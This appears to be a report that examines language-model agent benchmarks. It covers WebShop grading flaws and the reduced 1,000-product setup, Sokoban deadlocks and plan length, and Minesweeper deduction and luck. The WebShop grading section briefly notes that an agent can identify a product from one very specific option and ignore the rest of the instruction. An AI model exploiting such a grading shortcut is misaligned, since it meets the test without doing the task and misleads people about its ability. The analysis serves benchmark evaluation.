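| The instruction itself | 94.9 | 85.4% |
| The trained agent's query | 94.5 | 84.2% |
| The human expert's first query | 94.5 | 85.6% |
| The human expert's last query | 95.5 | 87.8% |

With the plain instruction as the query, the oracle succeeds 85.4% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the rule baseline. The search usually returns a product that would earn full marks, and the rule fails because it buys the first result. Better queries help little, as using the experts' final searches raises the oracle's success rate by only 2.4 points. The experts succeeded 59.6% of the time, so they often missed a perfect product that their own search had found.

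The result also shows that more than one product can often satisfy an instruction. The original product is missing from the results more than half the time when the query is the plain instruction, yet the oracle succeeds 85.4% of the time. In at least roughly a third of cases, it must have found a different product that earned full marks.

Yao and colleagues conclude that choosing is a major bottleneck. That seems right, but the gap between 29% and 85% overstates the agent's lack of skill, because the oracle also has information that no shopper can get. Suppose two suitcases are equally light, but the database lists only one as "lightweight". A shopper who reads both descriptions carefully may have to guess which one will earn credit, while the oracle has that information.

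### Shopping on Amazon and eBay

The researchers also tested the agents on amazon.com and ebay.com, using 100 of the test instructions and no further training. Since these sites have no hidden attributes or automatic grades, people scored the purchases with the same formula.

| Shopper | Amazon: task score | Amazon: success | eBay: task score | eBay: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule baseline | 45.8 | 19% | 31.7 | 7% |
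| Imitation agent | 61.5 | 27% | 58.2 | 21% |
| After reinforcement learning | 65.9 | 25% | 62.3 | 21% |
| Human | 88.2 | 65% | 79.7 | 40% |

The agents did about as well on Amazon as in WebShop and somewhat worse on eBay, where people also did worse. Yao and colleagues point out that eBay does not allow some of the products, such as food, and that its search engine sometimes returns no results for a long query.

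This is evidence that the agents had learned more than the quirks of one search engine, though it is stronger for the task score than for the success rate. On Amazon, the agent trained with reinforcement learning completed only six more of the 100 instructions than the rule did. Amazon's better search engine had doubled the rule's success rate.

The test also left out much of what makes real websites difficult. Scripts converted each live page into WebShop's plain text format and translated the agent's choices back into web addresses, so the agent never had to deal with the layout of an Amazon page. The scripts also handled option choices and purchases without sending them to the site. The test therefore covered searching and choosing among real products, a narrower skill than using a website. Later tests on live websites require agents to do more.

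### Can the program mark a good purchase as wrong?

How accurately WebShop scores a purchase depends on how well its hidden attributes describe the products. To create them, Yao and colleagues collected pairs of neighbouring words from titles and descriptions and ranked them with TF-IDF, a measure that favours terms common in one text and rare in others. They read the top 200 pairs in each category and removed those that made no sense, such as "oz ml", or were too vague, such as "hair color". This left 670 attributes across the shop, with an average of about three per product. The method can miss a quality that a seller describes in unusual words.

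The researchers checked the grading by hand on 200 human shopping sessions, half from average workers and half from experts. They gave a point if the product had the requested quality under another name, so an "easy carry" bag could count as "lightweight". They gave no point if the shopper chose blue when the requested cyan was available.

| Shoppers | Automatic task score | Score by hand | Difference |
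|---|---|---|---|
| Average workers | 74.9 | 76.3 | 1.4 |
| Experts | 81.5 | 89.9 | 8.4 |

The program scored both groups too low, especially the experts. The experts' attribute score rose from 78.1 to 88.2 when people did the grading. Because the error is larger for better shoppers, the benchmark is less able to tell good shoppers from very good ones. The success rate is probably affected more than the task score, because a single missed synonym makes a perfect purchase count as a failure.

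The check followed the automatic formula and added points for synonyms, but had no rule for taking points away, so it shows little about how often the program accepts a bad product. This seems possible because the program checks only the attributes, options and price on its list. A detail that the worker mentioned without ticking the matching box does not count. In a related shortcut that Yao and colleagues mention, an agent can find the product from a very specific option, such as "d17(dedicated right, back)", and ignore the rest of the instruction.

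### Why the human score is not a ceiling

An agent could exceed the expert success rate of 59.6%, since the best worker beat it by ten points and the oracle reached 87.8%. Results varied widely among the eight people tested, and the worst had a success rate of 10%, about the same as the rule that buys the first result.

Some of these failures came from impatience. The workers earned 70 cents per completed session, whatever their score, and the less successful ones tended to buy the first product they opened. One worker, looking for a stained glass wall lamp with a bronze finish, searched once, bought a lamp with a sunflower pattern and scored 0.33.

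Other failures came from the grading. The instructions told workers to look for options that match the request almost word for word and to ignore the pictures. In one example, a shopper wants blue ankle socks in size 11. One of the two products looks blue in its photograph but does not count as a match because its text does not mention a colour.

An agent can learn these habits from thousands of graded purchases, while the workers had only a guide and a few practice tasks. If a trained agent beats the workers' 59.6% on the same test, it is better than they were at meeting WebShop's grading criteria. But people would need to judge both sets of purchases to determine whether the agent's would please a customer more often.

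### The shop with 1,000 products

Many recent agents were tested on a smaller version of WebShop. The software that Yao and colleagues released loads only 1,000 products unless the user changes a setting. They describe this as a way to get "a faster environment preview", but some published results use it, including those of *TSBPO* and of Yu and colleagues, who inherited the setting from the code they built on. That code derives from the training framework that Feng and colleagues released with GiGPO, so other papers that build on the framework may well use the same setting.

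A smaller shop makes searching much easier. The 50 search results cover one product in 20 when the shop has 1,000 products, and about one in 24,000 when it has all 1.18 million. With 1,000 products, even a poorly worded query should usually bring up the right one. A smaller shop also has fewer acceptable substitutes, which makes the task slightly harder, but an agent that can easily find the original product has less need of them.

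The instructions also seem to differ in the 1,000-product version. The full shop has 12,087 human-written instructions for its 1.18 million products, a rate that would give 1,000 products about ten. But the sample run in Yao and colleagues' guide loads 6,910 goals for its 1,000 products, so the software must be composing nearly all of them from the product data. Yu and colleagues likewise describe goals that the environment constructs from its catalogue. Such goals probably stay closer to the database's wording than a crowd worker's "puffy soles" does, which would also make matching easier.

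Other papers do not state how many products their shop contains. One is by Jung and colleagues, who train on the 10,587 original training instructions and test on all 500 original test instructions. Another is *G-Skill* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports one of the highest success rates, but on only 64 test tasks.

| Paper | Products | Test | Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
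| Yao and colleagues | 1.18 million | 500 human-written instructions | Trained, 2022 | 29% |
| *TSBPO* | 1,000 | 500 goals, six attempts each | Trained | 81.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | 1,000 | 500 goals, four attempts each | Trained, 3 billion parameters | 54–65% |
| Yu and colleagues | 1,000 | 500 goals, four attempts each | Trained, 7 billion parameters | 66–72% |
| Jung and colleagues | Not stated | 500 original test instructions | Trained, 2 and 4 billion parameters | 38–48% |
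| Hou and colleagues | Not stated | 64 tasks | Trained, 3 billion parameters | 92.8% |

The rates for repeated attempts are averages over all attempts, so they do not give credit for the best of several tries.

Two of these papers train a small Qwen model with ordinary GRPO, so comparing them gives a rough check on how much the test itself matters. Yu and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model succeeds on 59.2% of WebShop goals, and Jung and colleagues' newer four-billion-parameter model succeeds on 45.7%. On ALFWorld, the first model succeeds on 71.3% of tasks and the second on 93.8%. The second model does not look like a weaker agent, so its lower WebShop score more likely reflects a harder test. The papers also differ in prompts and length of training, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the original instructions.

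Researchers can use results from the small shop to compare training methods under the same conditions, but not to claim that an agent has overtaken the human experts, who scored 59.6% in a shop more than a thousand times larger. The results aren't comparable with the oracle's 85.4% either, which would probably have been higher with only 1,000 products to search.

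## Sokoban: how board size and box count set the difficulty

Sokoban is hard mainly because the player cannot undo some moves. It does not have WebShop's grading errors or hidden information.

### The rules and a fatal push

Sokoban is a Japanese puzzle from around 1980. The player moves up, down, left or right on a grid, and walking into a box pushes it one cell in the same direction if the cell beyond it is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once. Any box can go on any target.

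Language models usually receive the board as rows of characters. In one common notation, # is a wall, _ is floor, $ is a box, a full stop is a target and @ is the player. Other harnesses use other symbols, such as X for a box and O for a target. Here is a small board with one box:

```
######
#_$@.#
#____#
#____#
#____#
######
```

The player stands between the box and the target. To push the box right, the player first has to get to its left side, so it goes down, left, left and up. It then moves right twice, pushing the box onto the target. The solution takes six moves, two of which are pushes.

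If the player starts by moving left instead, the box goes into the top left corner and is stuck there for good. To push it back to the right, the player would have to stand inside the left wall, and to push it down, inside the top wall. A position from which no sequence of moves can solve the puzzle is called a deadlock. The push was legal, and nothing on the new board marks it as a mistake.

A box can become impossible to move to its target even when it isn't in a corner. The box in the example begins against the top wall, so the player can only slide it along that wall. If the target were one row lower, the puzzle would be impossible from the start. Two boxes side by side against a wall also block each other permanently. With several boxes, moving them in the wrong order can close off a path or trap a box that was already in place, as *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026)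 points out.

Some harnesses help the agent avoid getting boxes stuck. In their prompt, Jiang and colleagues warn the agent not to push boxes into corners, or against walls where it can't move them again.

### Counting the positions

A simple way to measure a board is to count its possible positions. With n free cells and b boxes, there are C(n, b) ways to choose the cells for the boxes, and the player can stand on any of the n − b cells that remain. This gives at most

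C(n, b) × (n − b)

positions. The outer ring of a 6×6 board is wall, which leaves 16 inner cells. With two boxes, the result is 120 × 14 = 1,680.

| Board | Inner cells | 1 box | 2 boxes | 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 16 | 240 | 1,680 | 7,280 |
| 8×8 | 36 | 1,260 | 21,420 | 235,620 |
| 10×10 | 64 | 4,032 | 124,992 | 2,541,504 |

The real numbers are lower because most boards have inner walls and the player cannot reach every position. Jiang and colleagues train on 6×6 boards with two boxes, and the sample board in their prompt has three inner walls. That leaves 13 free cells and at most 858 positions.

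A computer can work through all of these. Breadth-first search, a basic search method, lists every position one move from the start, then every position two moves away, and so on, skipping any it has already seen. It stops when all the boxes are on targets, which gives a shortest solution. If it runs out of new positions first, the puzzle has no solution. Each position allows at most four moves, so a 6×6 board with two boxes requires checking at most 6,720 moves, which takes a fraction of a second. Even the largest boards in the table require only about ten million checks.

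Papers on language models often mention that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, a result Joseph Culberson published in 1997. This means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) uses the result to distinguish Sokoban from Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle for which a program can decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists.

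The complexity result describes how the difficulty of the worst boards grows as boards get larger without limit. No known method stays fast on all of them, so researchers can always make harder puzzles. A 6×6 board with 1,680 positions is still easy to search, whatever complexity class the general problem belongs to.

### Why boards of the same size differ

The number of positions alone is a poor guide to difficulty. By the formula, a straight corridor of 100 cells with one box has up to 100 × 99 = 9,900 positions, more than a 6×6 board with three boxes. But the player has nothing to decide in the corridor and just pushes the box straight ahead to the target.

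Puzzles with many boxes can also be manageable if there is enough room. *Solving Multi-Agent Sokoban via LaCAM* (2026) describes a search program for a version of the game with many players. Given ten seconds per puzzle, the program solved some puzzles with more than 100 boxes, though the layouts were not chosen to be especially difficult. It had more trouble with many boxes than with many players, probably because each extra box creates more ways to reach a dead end.

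The shortest solution gives a better idea of what the agent has to do than board size or box count. The number of moves in it shows how long the agent must go without a serious mistake, and the number of pushes shows how many of those moves change the puzzle. The layout of the walls affects both numbers, and it also determines how many legal pushes lead to a deadlock and how soon the deadlock becomes visible.

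Researchers control these features in different ways. *Looped Actor* (2026) uses Boxoban, a collection in which every board is 10×10, so the difficulty comes from the walls and from pushes that the player can't reverse. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses 200 one-box puzzles and checks by breadth-first search that each can be solved within 20 steps. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) has separate test sets for deadlocks and for "structural forks", where the agent has several legal moves and some lead to dead ends. Each set contains 100 episodes with two, three or four boxes.

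At the high end, the Sokoban tasks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) have up to 78 boxes, and the paper's baseline planner found plans of up to 860 steps. A Sokoban success rate therefore means little without a description of the boards.

### Building a puzzle backward from its solution

If a program places walls, boxes and targets at random, many of the resulting puzzles have no solution. A common remedy is to start from the solved position and play backward. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, generate their boards in this way:

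1. The program places inner walls at random and keeps the room only if all its floor cells are connected.
2. It chooses the targets and puts a box on each one.
3. It pulls the boxes away from the targets, recording every position it reaches and how many pulls that took.
4. It picks a position with the desired number of pulls as the start of the puzzle.

Every pull is a push in reverse, so a solution must exist. In the example above, placing the box on the target, pulling it two cells to the left and then walking the player around the box gives the starting position.

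This method ensures that a puzzle is solvable, but not that it is difficult, since a box that is two pulls from its target may need only two pushes. Zhang, Tan and colleagues therefore run a solver on each puzzle and keep it only if the minimum number of pushes is between twice the number of boxes and 20. Their main test has 225 puzzles, 25 for each combination of three board sizes (6×6, 8×8 and 10×10) and three box counts (one, two and three). The solver's solutions range from 2 to 67 moves, with a median of 19. Although the test is balanced across board sizes and box counts, half of its puzzles need six pushes or fewer.

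### The o1-preview test of 2024

In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues gave 55 Sokoban puzzles to o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The boards ranged from 4×4 to 10×10, with one to four boxes. The researchers described each puzzle in PDDL, the planning notation ALFWorld also uses, so the model received a list of facts and had to return a complete plan.

The o1-preview model solved 7 of the 55 Sokoban puzzles (12.7%), at a total cost of $43. The smaller o1-mini solved 6, and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model without the same training in reasoning, solved none. Fast Downward, a standard planning program, solved all the planning problems in the paper's dataset, taking about 0.12 seconds for each on a personal computer.

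The researchers then connected the model to a program that checks plans. If a plan was wrong, the program returned feedback and the model tried again. After seven rounds, the combined system had solved 43.6% of the puzzles, at a cost of $203. The program did not search for solutions, so the model still produced every plan itself.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They show that o1-preview could not reliably solve puzzles that are easy for a planning program, but not why. Breadth-first search reads every cell correctly and records every position it has visited. A language model might fail because it chooses badly among plans, but also because it loses track of a box or miscounts the squares in a row.

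### SokoBench: long plans without decisions

In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tried to separate plan length from plan complexity. They used corridors one cell wide, with the player at one end, the target at the other and a single box in between. The corridors were 5 to 100 cells long, in steps of five, and appeared in four orientations. A model had to write out the whole solution at once, and the answer counted only if it exactly matched the one correct sequence.

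Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B, with eight tries per corridor and orientation. All three models did fairly well on short corridors, but they did worse as the corridors got longer and eventually almost always failed. The researchers place the start of the decline at about 25 moves and describe it as a "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity".

They also give a simpler explanation. Suppose a model miscounts with probability p at each step. Its chance of completing a corridor of length ℓ without an error is about

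(1 − p)^ℓ

If a model has a 2% chance of error at each step, its chance of making no errors is 60% over 25 steps and 13% over 100. A model can therefore go from usually right to usually wrong as the number of steps grows, without reaching any special limit on planning. This calculation doesn't explain every result. GPT-5-mini did unexpectedly well at a length of about 50, which the researchers suspect was due to memorization.

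The errors also suggest that the models had trouble counting. Models often moved in the right direction but for the wrong number of steps. On longer corridors they sometimes repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens. In some answers the player ended on the target, which is impossible because the box is in the way.

This failure is hard to attribute to planning because the corridor contains no alternatives to choose between. Monti and colleagues acknowledge that the test leaves out the deadlocks and branching of ordinary Sokoban. The test also differs from the agent tests in which a model sees the board after each move. Such an agent would not need to count, because it could keep moving in the same direction until the box reached the target.

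Other models have since done much better on the longest corridors. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), since revised to include SokoBench, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% of corridors of 90 to 100 cells and Gemini 3 Flash solved 76%, both without any tools. The decline after 25 moves that Monti and colleagues found in the three models they tested therefore does not hold for language models in general.

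### When the model can use a planner

If a model fails because it can't search, giving it a search program should solve the problem. Monti and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini, supplying the rules of Sokoban in PDDL. The model only had to describe the particular corridor in the same notation, and a planning program then found the solution.

The improvement was modest. The model wrote a description with invalid syntax in only seven of 320 trials, so the planner could nearly always run. When a trial failed, it was usually because the model had described a different corridor from the one it was shown, often one of the wrong length, and the planner had solved that corridor instead. Results were worse for vertical corridors, perhaps because each cell is on a new line of text. Since the planner did all the searching, the remaining failures must come from how the model read the board and wrote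 it down.

La Malfa and colleagues built a more elaborate system in which several language-model agents write and revise the PDDL description before a planner solves it. The table shows results for corridors of 90 to 100 cells.

| Model | Alone | With the planning system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | about 13% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 68% |

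The figure for GPT-5-mini alone is an average of SokoBench's results. The planning system helped the two weaker models but greatly reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's score. The model can make mistakes when translating a board into PDDL, and if it can already solve the corridor, these mistakes may lower its score more than the planner raises it. La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge the answers, and on other tasks the score changed by up to 12 points when it judged the same answers repeatedly, so small differences in the table are not meaningful.

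A tool can also do the lookahead for the model. In *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a language model suggests moves, and a search program tries out continuations on an exact copy of the game before choosing one. If such a system solves a puzzle, much of its success is due to the search. A model that can run code could sensibly solve Sokoban by writing its own breadth-first search, but its score would then measure programming and accurate copying of the board more than planning in text.

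### Separating reading, tracking and planning

Zhang, Tan and colleagues designed the GridProbe test to find out which of these abilities is missing. They gave the 225 puzzles to seven models that accept both text and images. Each puzzle appeared once as a text grid and once as a picture. The models either wrote a complete plan in one reply or chose at most three moves at a time, seeing the new board after each turn. Either way, they could use at most three times the number of moves in the solver's solution.

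| Model | Full plan, text | Full plan, image | Up to three moves at a time, text | Up to three moves at a time, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | 82.2% | 84.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6.1 | 66.2% | 61.8% | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 8.9% | 1.3% | 32.4% | 5.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Random moves solve 0.5% of the puzzles. Two further small models never exceeded 0.9%.

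When GPT-6.1 had to write a complete plan from text, it solved fewer puzzles as the number of boxes rose: 58 of the 75 puzzles with one box, 51 with two and 40 with three. More boxes also mean longer plans, so these results don't show how much of the drop was due to the boxes themselves and how much to plan length.

To find the causes of failure, Zhang, Tan and colleagues asked the models simpler questions about the same kinds of boards. One was whether the player would walk, push a box or be blocked on a single move. Another was where the player would be after up to 20 moves. With text boards, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 100% of the first kind and 99.2% of the second correctly, while GPT-6.1 scored 98.2% and 86.7%.

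The difference in tracking probably explains why GPT-6.1 gained 19 points from seeing the board again every few moves, while Gemini gained only four. With these updates, the two models did about equally well. A test that requires the full plan at once would have ranked Gemini far ahead, partly because of its better memory for positions.

Even with regular updates, the two models failed in 140 episodes across text and images, and 131 of these ended in a deadlock. The researchers conclude that planning is the main weakness of these models. This seems right, but they reach it by ruling out the alternatives, and they tested the two models' tracking only on 6×6 and 8×8 boards. A third of the puzzles are larger.

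A comparison with mazes supports their conclusion. The mazes use the same graphics and controls but have no boxes, so the player can always go back. With text boards and regular updates, GPT-6.1 solved 96.4% of the mazes and Gemini solved all of them. The mazes are also easier because their shortest solutions take at most 17 moves.

When GPT-6.1 wrote complete plans from text, 22 of them ended in a deadlock. In 17 of these, it had pushed a box into a corner or against a wall where the box could no longer reach a target. A few lines of code can detect both kinds of deadlock. The GridProbe prompt explains the rules but, unlike Jiang and colleagues' prompt, does not warn about corners and walls, so this kind of advice could explain part of the difference between Sokoban scores.

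GridProbe did not include the larger GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model. The closest evidence for these models comes from sliding puzzles. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 960 trials, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 56%. A player can usually reverse a wrong move in a sliding puzzle, so these results do not show how well the models would avoid deadlocks in Sokoban. They do suggest that language models could score higher than about 85% on small Sokoban boards.

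### What improves when a small model improves

The small open models in GridProbe failed for more basic reasons. Given the board as text, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct correctly predicted the result of a single move in 28.7% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 98.3% when the researchers told it in words what the next two cells contained, which shows that it could apply the rules but could not find the relevant cells on the board.

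Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, predicted 85.7% of single moves correctly when it reasoned before answering and 22.3% with its reasoning mode off. This matters for research on training because Jiang and colleagues train the related Qwen3-4B with this mode off, although their prompt asks for some step-by-step reasoning. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 6.8% of 6×6 puzzles with two boxes. After training, it solved 22.9% on the first attempt with ordinary GRPO, 41.6% with GiGPO, and 42.4% with their own method, LaMer.

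These gains are real, but a simple search program would solve the whole test. The success rate cannot show whether the model became better at planning or learned to find the player and boxes in a grid of characters, which would also prevent many failures. The trained agents still did worse when the researchers added more boxes, which fits either explanation.

A training experiment by Zhang, Tan and colleagues shows that the second explanation is possible. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 20,000 exercises in reading pictures of boards, with no moves or plans in them. The training changed only the parts of the model that process images, not the part that does the planning. Its success with images rose from 5.8% to 20.4% because it could see the board better, while the number of episodes that ended in a deadlock barely changed, from 157 to 155.

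Fine-tuning the same model on 8,000 puzzles with the solver's answers lowered its success rate with text input from 32.4% to 18.7%. The model became better at imitating the written solutions but made more moves per turn and ran into more deadlocks. The solver's answers list only moves that work, so they give the model no examples of plausible pushes that it should avoid.

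## Minesweeper: how mine count sets the difficulty, and where luck enters

Even a perfect Minesweeper player loses some games, because some positions require a guess, while a perfect Sokoban player would solve every solvable puzzle. An agent that wins 80% of its Minesweeper games could therefore be making many mistakes or almost none, depending on how often its boards require guessing.

### The rules and the text board

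The board hides a fixed number of mines under random cells, and the player has to open all the others, one at a time. Each safe cell shows how many of its neighbours, including diagonal ones, contain mines.

In the text version that Jiang and colleagues use, a question mark stands for an unopened cell, and a digit shows how many mines are next to an opened cell. A full stop marks a blank cell, which is an opened cell with no mines next to it. The prompt gives the size of the board and the number of mines, and the agent replies with a row and a column, such as (6, 1). The first cell it opens is always safe.

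When the agent opens a blank cell, the program also opens every blank cell connected to it and the numbered cells around them. This saves the agent many turns, and the agent could have worked out that these cells were safe, since no neighbour of a blank cell contains a mine.

### A deduction from two numbers

Here is a 6×6 board with 3 mines after the player has opened the bottom left corner, (6, 1):

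```
     1 2 3 4 5 6
1    ? ? ? ? ? ?
2    ? ? ? ? ? ?
3    1 1 1 1 1 1
4    . . . . . .
5    . . . . . .
6    . . . . . .
```

That single click opened 24 cells. The 1 at (3, 1) has two unopened neighbours, (2, 1) and (2, 2), so exactly one of them is a mine. The 1 at (3, 2) touches the same two cells and also (2, 3). Its only mine must be one of the first two, so (2, 3) is safe, but a player needs both numbers to prove it.

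*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) writes such clues as equations, in which X is 1 for a mine and 0 for a safe cell:

X₂₁ + X₂₂ = 1

X₂₁ + X₂₂ + X₂₃ = 1

Subtracting the first from the second gives X₂₃ = 0.

The same argument from the right-hand side shows that (2, 4) is safe. The mine next to the 1 at (3, 3) must then be at (2, 2), and the mine next to the 1 at (3, 4) must be at (2, 5). The player can now open the other four cells in row 2 and use their numbers to find the third mine. If it is at (1, 4), the player can finish the board without guessing, but needs ten clicks in total.

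*The Bullets Puzzle* (Neller and Tran, 2022), a paper on a pencil-and-paper version of Minesweeper, sorts deductions into three types. The simplest uses one clue, the next combines several, and the last also uses the total number of mines. An agent that can only handle single clues would get stuck on the board above right after its first click.

### A position that forces a guess

The next board has the same size and number of mines, and the player has opened (6, 6):

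```
     1 2 3 4 5 6
1    ? 1 . . . .
2    ? 3 1 . . .
3    ? ? 1 . . .
4    2 2 1 . . .
5    . . . . . .
6    . . . . . .
```

One click has opened 32 of the 33 safe cells. The 2 at (4, 1) has only two unopened neighbours, (3, 1) and (3, 2), so both are mines. The third mine is at (1, 1) or (2, 1). The only opened cells next to either position are (1, 2) and (2, 2). Both cells touch both positions, so their numbers would be the same wherever the mine is. The player has to guess and will lose half the time.

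Neller and Tran show a similar board position from the Windows version of the game. They regard such positions as a design flaw, since people generally expect to be able to solve a logic puzzle by logic.

This trap is rare. It occurs in 16 of the 7,140 ways to place three mines on a 6×6 board, or 0.2%, counting all four corners and both directions. A player may also have to guess at the start of a game, though usually at better odds. Suppose the first click is in a corner and shows a 1. One of the three neighbouring cells is a mine, so each carries a 33% risk. The other 32 cells share the remaining two mines, so each carries a risk of 2/32, or about 6%. A good player therefore opens a cell away from the number, while an agent that opens one next to it takes more than five times the risk.

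One cell can be a better guess than another even when both are equally likely to be mines. *TeddySweeper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that also estimates how likely each guess is to make further deductions possible. In one example, three cells each have a one-in-three chance of being a mine, but two of them score twice as high as the third because opening them would probably reveal more.

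### Density, board size and the first click

The safe first click rules out one of the 36 cells on a 6×6 board, so three mines can be in C(35, 3) = 6,545 arrangements. On a board with N cells and m mines, the chance that a first click on a cell with k neighbours is blank is

C(N − 1 − k, m) ÷ C(N − 1, m)

The table gives this chance for a corner, which has three neighbours, and for a cell away from the edges, which has eight. The figures hold if every arrangement is equally likely.

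| Board | Mine density | Possible layouts | Blank first click, corner | Blank first click, away from edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6, 3 mines | 8% | 6,545 | 76% | 45% |
| 9×9, 10 mines | 12% | about 1.6 trillion | 67% | 33% |
| 5×5, 4 mines | 16% | 10,626 | 56% | 17% |
| 6×6, 6 mines | 17% | 1,623,160 | 56% | 18% |

The number of possible mine layouts is a poor measure of how hard a board is to play. The standard 9×9 beginner's board has over 100 million times as many layouts as the 5×5 board, but its mines are further apart and the first click is more likely to open a large area. A larger board mainly gives the player more cells to clear and more chances to make a mistake.

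The first click matters a great deal when there are few mines. On the 6×6 board with 3 mines, an agent that has learned to start in a corner gets a blank opening 76% of the time, compared with 45% for one that starts in the middle. If the mines are in three of the corners, a click in the fourth opens all 33 safe cells and wins the game. A success rate on this board therefore counts some wins that required little or no deduction.

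In some versions of the game, the first click can hit a mine. *A Minesweeper Solver Using Logic Inference, CSP and Sampling* (2018) puts the chance of this at 15% on its simplest level. Chris Studholme, who wrote an early solver, also notes in *Minesweeper as a Constraint Satisfaction Problem* that a good start is important.

As mine density rises, large openings become less common and the player has to combine more clues. Neller and Tran studied puzzles that never require a guess and use bullets in place of mines. They found that deductions most often required several clues when bullets filled about 30% of the cells. With far fewer or far more bullets, a single clue was enough more often. They also cite a 2020 study by Dempsey and Guinn in which the computing time needed to reason about Minesweeper grew exponentially once mines filled more than 20% of the cells. All the boards in the table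 are below 20%, and the common 6×6 board with 3 mines is far below it.

### The ceiling set by luck

Suppose a share g of boards forces the player to make one even guess, and the other boards need no guessing. A perfect player wins all the others and half of these, so the best possible success rate is

(1 − g) + g/2 = 1 − g/2

If one board in five forces a 50/50 guess and the rest need no guessing, the ceiling on the win rate is 90%. Real boards can require several guesses, or guesses at better odds, so the ceiling is the average, over all boards, of a perfect player's chance of winning.

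Strong solvers show roughly how well any player can do. Wu and colleagues ran theirs on 100,000 games for each board size except the largest, where they ran 10,000.

| Board | Mine density | Solver's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9, 10 mines | 12% | 91.8% |
| 8×8, 10 mines | 16% | 81.5% |
| 16×16, 40 mines | 16% | 77.8% |
| 16×30, 99 mines | 21% | 38.8% |

The first click on the 9×9 board must have been safe, because an unprotected first click would hit a mine 12% of the time and the solver lost only 8% of its games. The table also helps separate the effect of density from that of size. Shrinking the board from 9×9 to 8×8 with the same ten mines raises the density and lowers the win rate by ten points. Going from 8×8 to 16×16 at the same density quadruples the board's area but lowers the win rate by less than four points.

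If every loss on the 9×9 board came from a single 50/50 guess, g would be about 16%. The true figure could differ, since some guesses are not 50/50 and a better solver might win more games. Because a better solver might win more, a solver's win rate is a lower bound on the highest achievable win rate.

Wu and colleagues did not test 5×5 or 6×6 boards. The 6×6 board with 3 mines has a lower mine density than the 9×9 board and fewer cells to clear, so the best achievable win rate on it is probably above 92%. If so, when an agent wins half its games there, luck explains only a small part of its losses.

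Guessing is still a necessary skill. In *Neural Network Learner for Minesweeper* (2022), a trained neural network came within a few percentage points of a strong solver, but its win rate fell drastically when it was not allowed to guess.

### What the complexity results mean for small boards

In 2000, Richard Kaye proved that deciding whether any arrangement of mines fits the numbers on a partly opened Minesweeper board is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Papers often describe the game itself as NP-complete, but a player never has to answer Kaye's question, because the numbers in a real game always fit at least one arrangement.

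In 2011, Scott, Stege and van Rooij studied a question closer to what players do, which is whether a player can deduce the contents of at least one unopened cell on a board known to be consistent. They proved that this problem is co-NP-complete. Proving a cell safe means ruling out every arrangement with a mine there, and no known method does this quickly on all large boards. Playing well also involves choosing the best guess. De Bondt's *The computational complexity of Minesweeper* (2012) showed that finding all the mines with the highest possible probability is PP-hard, which roughly means it is at least as hard as deciding whether more than half of a huge set of possibilities meet some condition. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of such results, lists several other questions about the same board, so the claim that "Minesweeper is NP-complete" is incomplete unless it specifies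 the question.

As with Sokoban, these results matter little for small boards. On a 6×6 board with 3 mines, a short program can list all 6,545 layouts, discard those that contradict the visible numbers, and count how often each cell holds a mine in the remaining layouts. The program can identify every safe cell and calculate the exact risk of every other cell almost instantly.

The 9×9 board has too many layouts to list, but a solver can skip most of them by treating separate areas of the board independently. If one area has three possible arrangements and another has five, it examines 3 + 5 = 8 cases instead of 3 × 5 = 15. With this method, Wu and colleagues' program needed about 0.13 seconds per 9×9 game on an inexpensive computer. Without it, the 100,000 games would have taken more than two weeks.

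### The first test of language models, in 2023

*Assessing Logical Puzzle Solving in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2023) uses Minesweeper because the researchers expected models to know the rules but not to have seen boards in the paper's text format during training. They made 100 5×5 boards with 4 mines each and told the models to open the centre cell first. On a random board of this kind, a safe centre cell has no adjacent mines only 17% of the time, but the researchers selected boards on which the first click opened at least ten cells.

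| Player | Boards | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| People, using the graphical game | 100 | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | 100 | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 0% |

The rules also differed from those in later agent tests. A player could flag suspected mines, and a board counted as solved only if the player had flagged every mine and nothing else. The models had at most ten actions, while people needed about six on average. In one game, GPT-4 wrote "F(3,1)" to flag a cell when the correct command was "R(3,1)", which ended the game.

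Ten boards are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A player who wins 20% of the time would still lose all ten games about 11% of the time. The result shows that GPT-4 was much worse than the people, but its true success rate on these boards may not have been zero.

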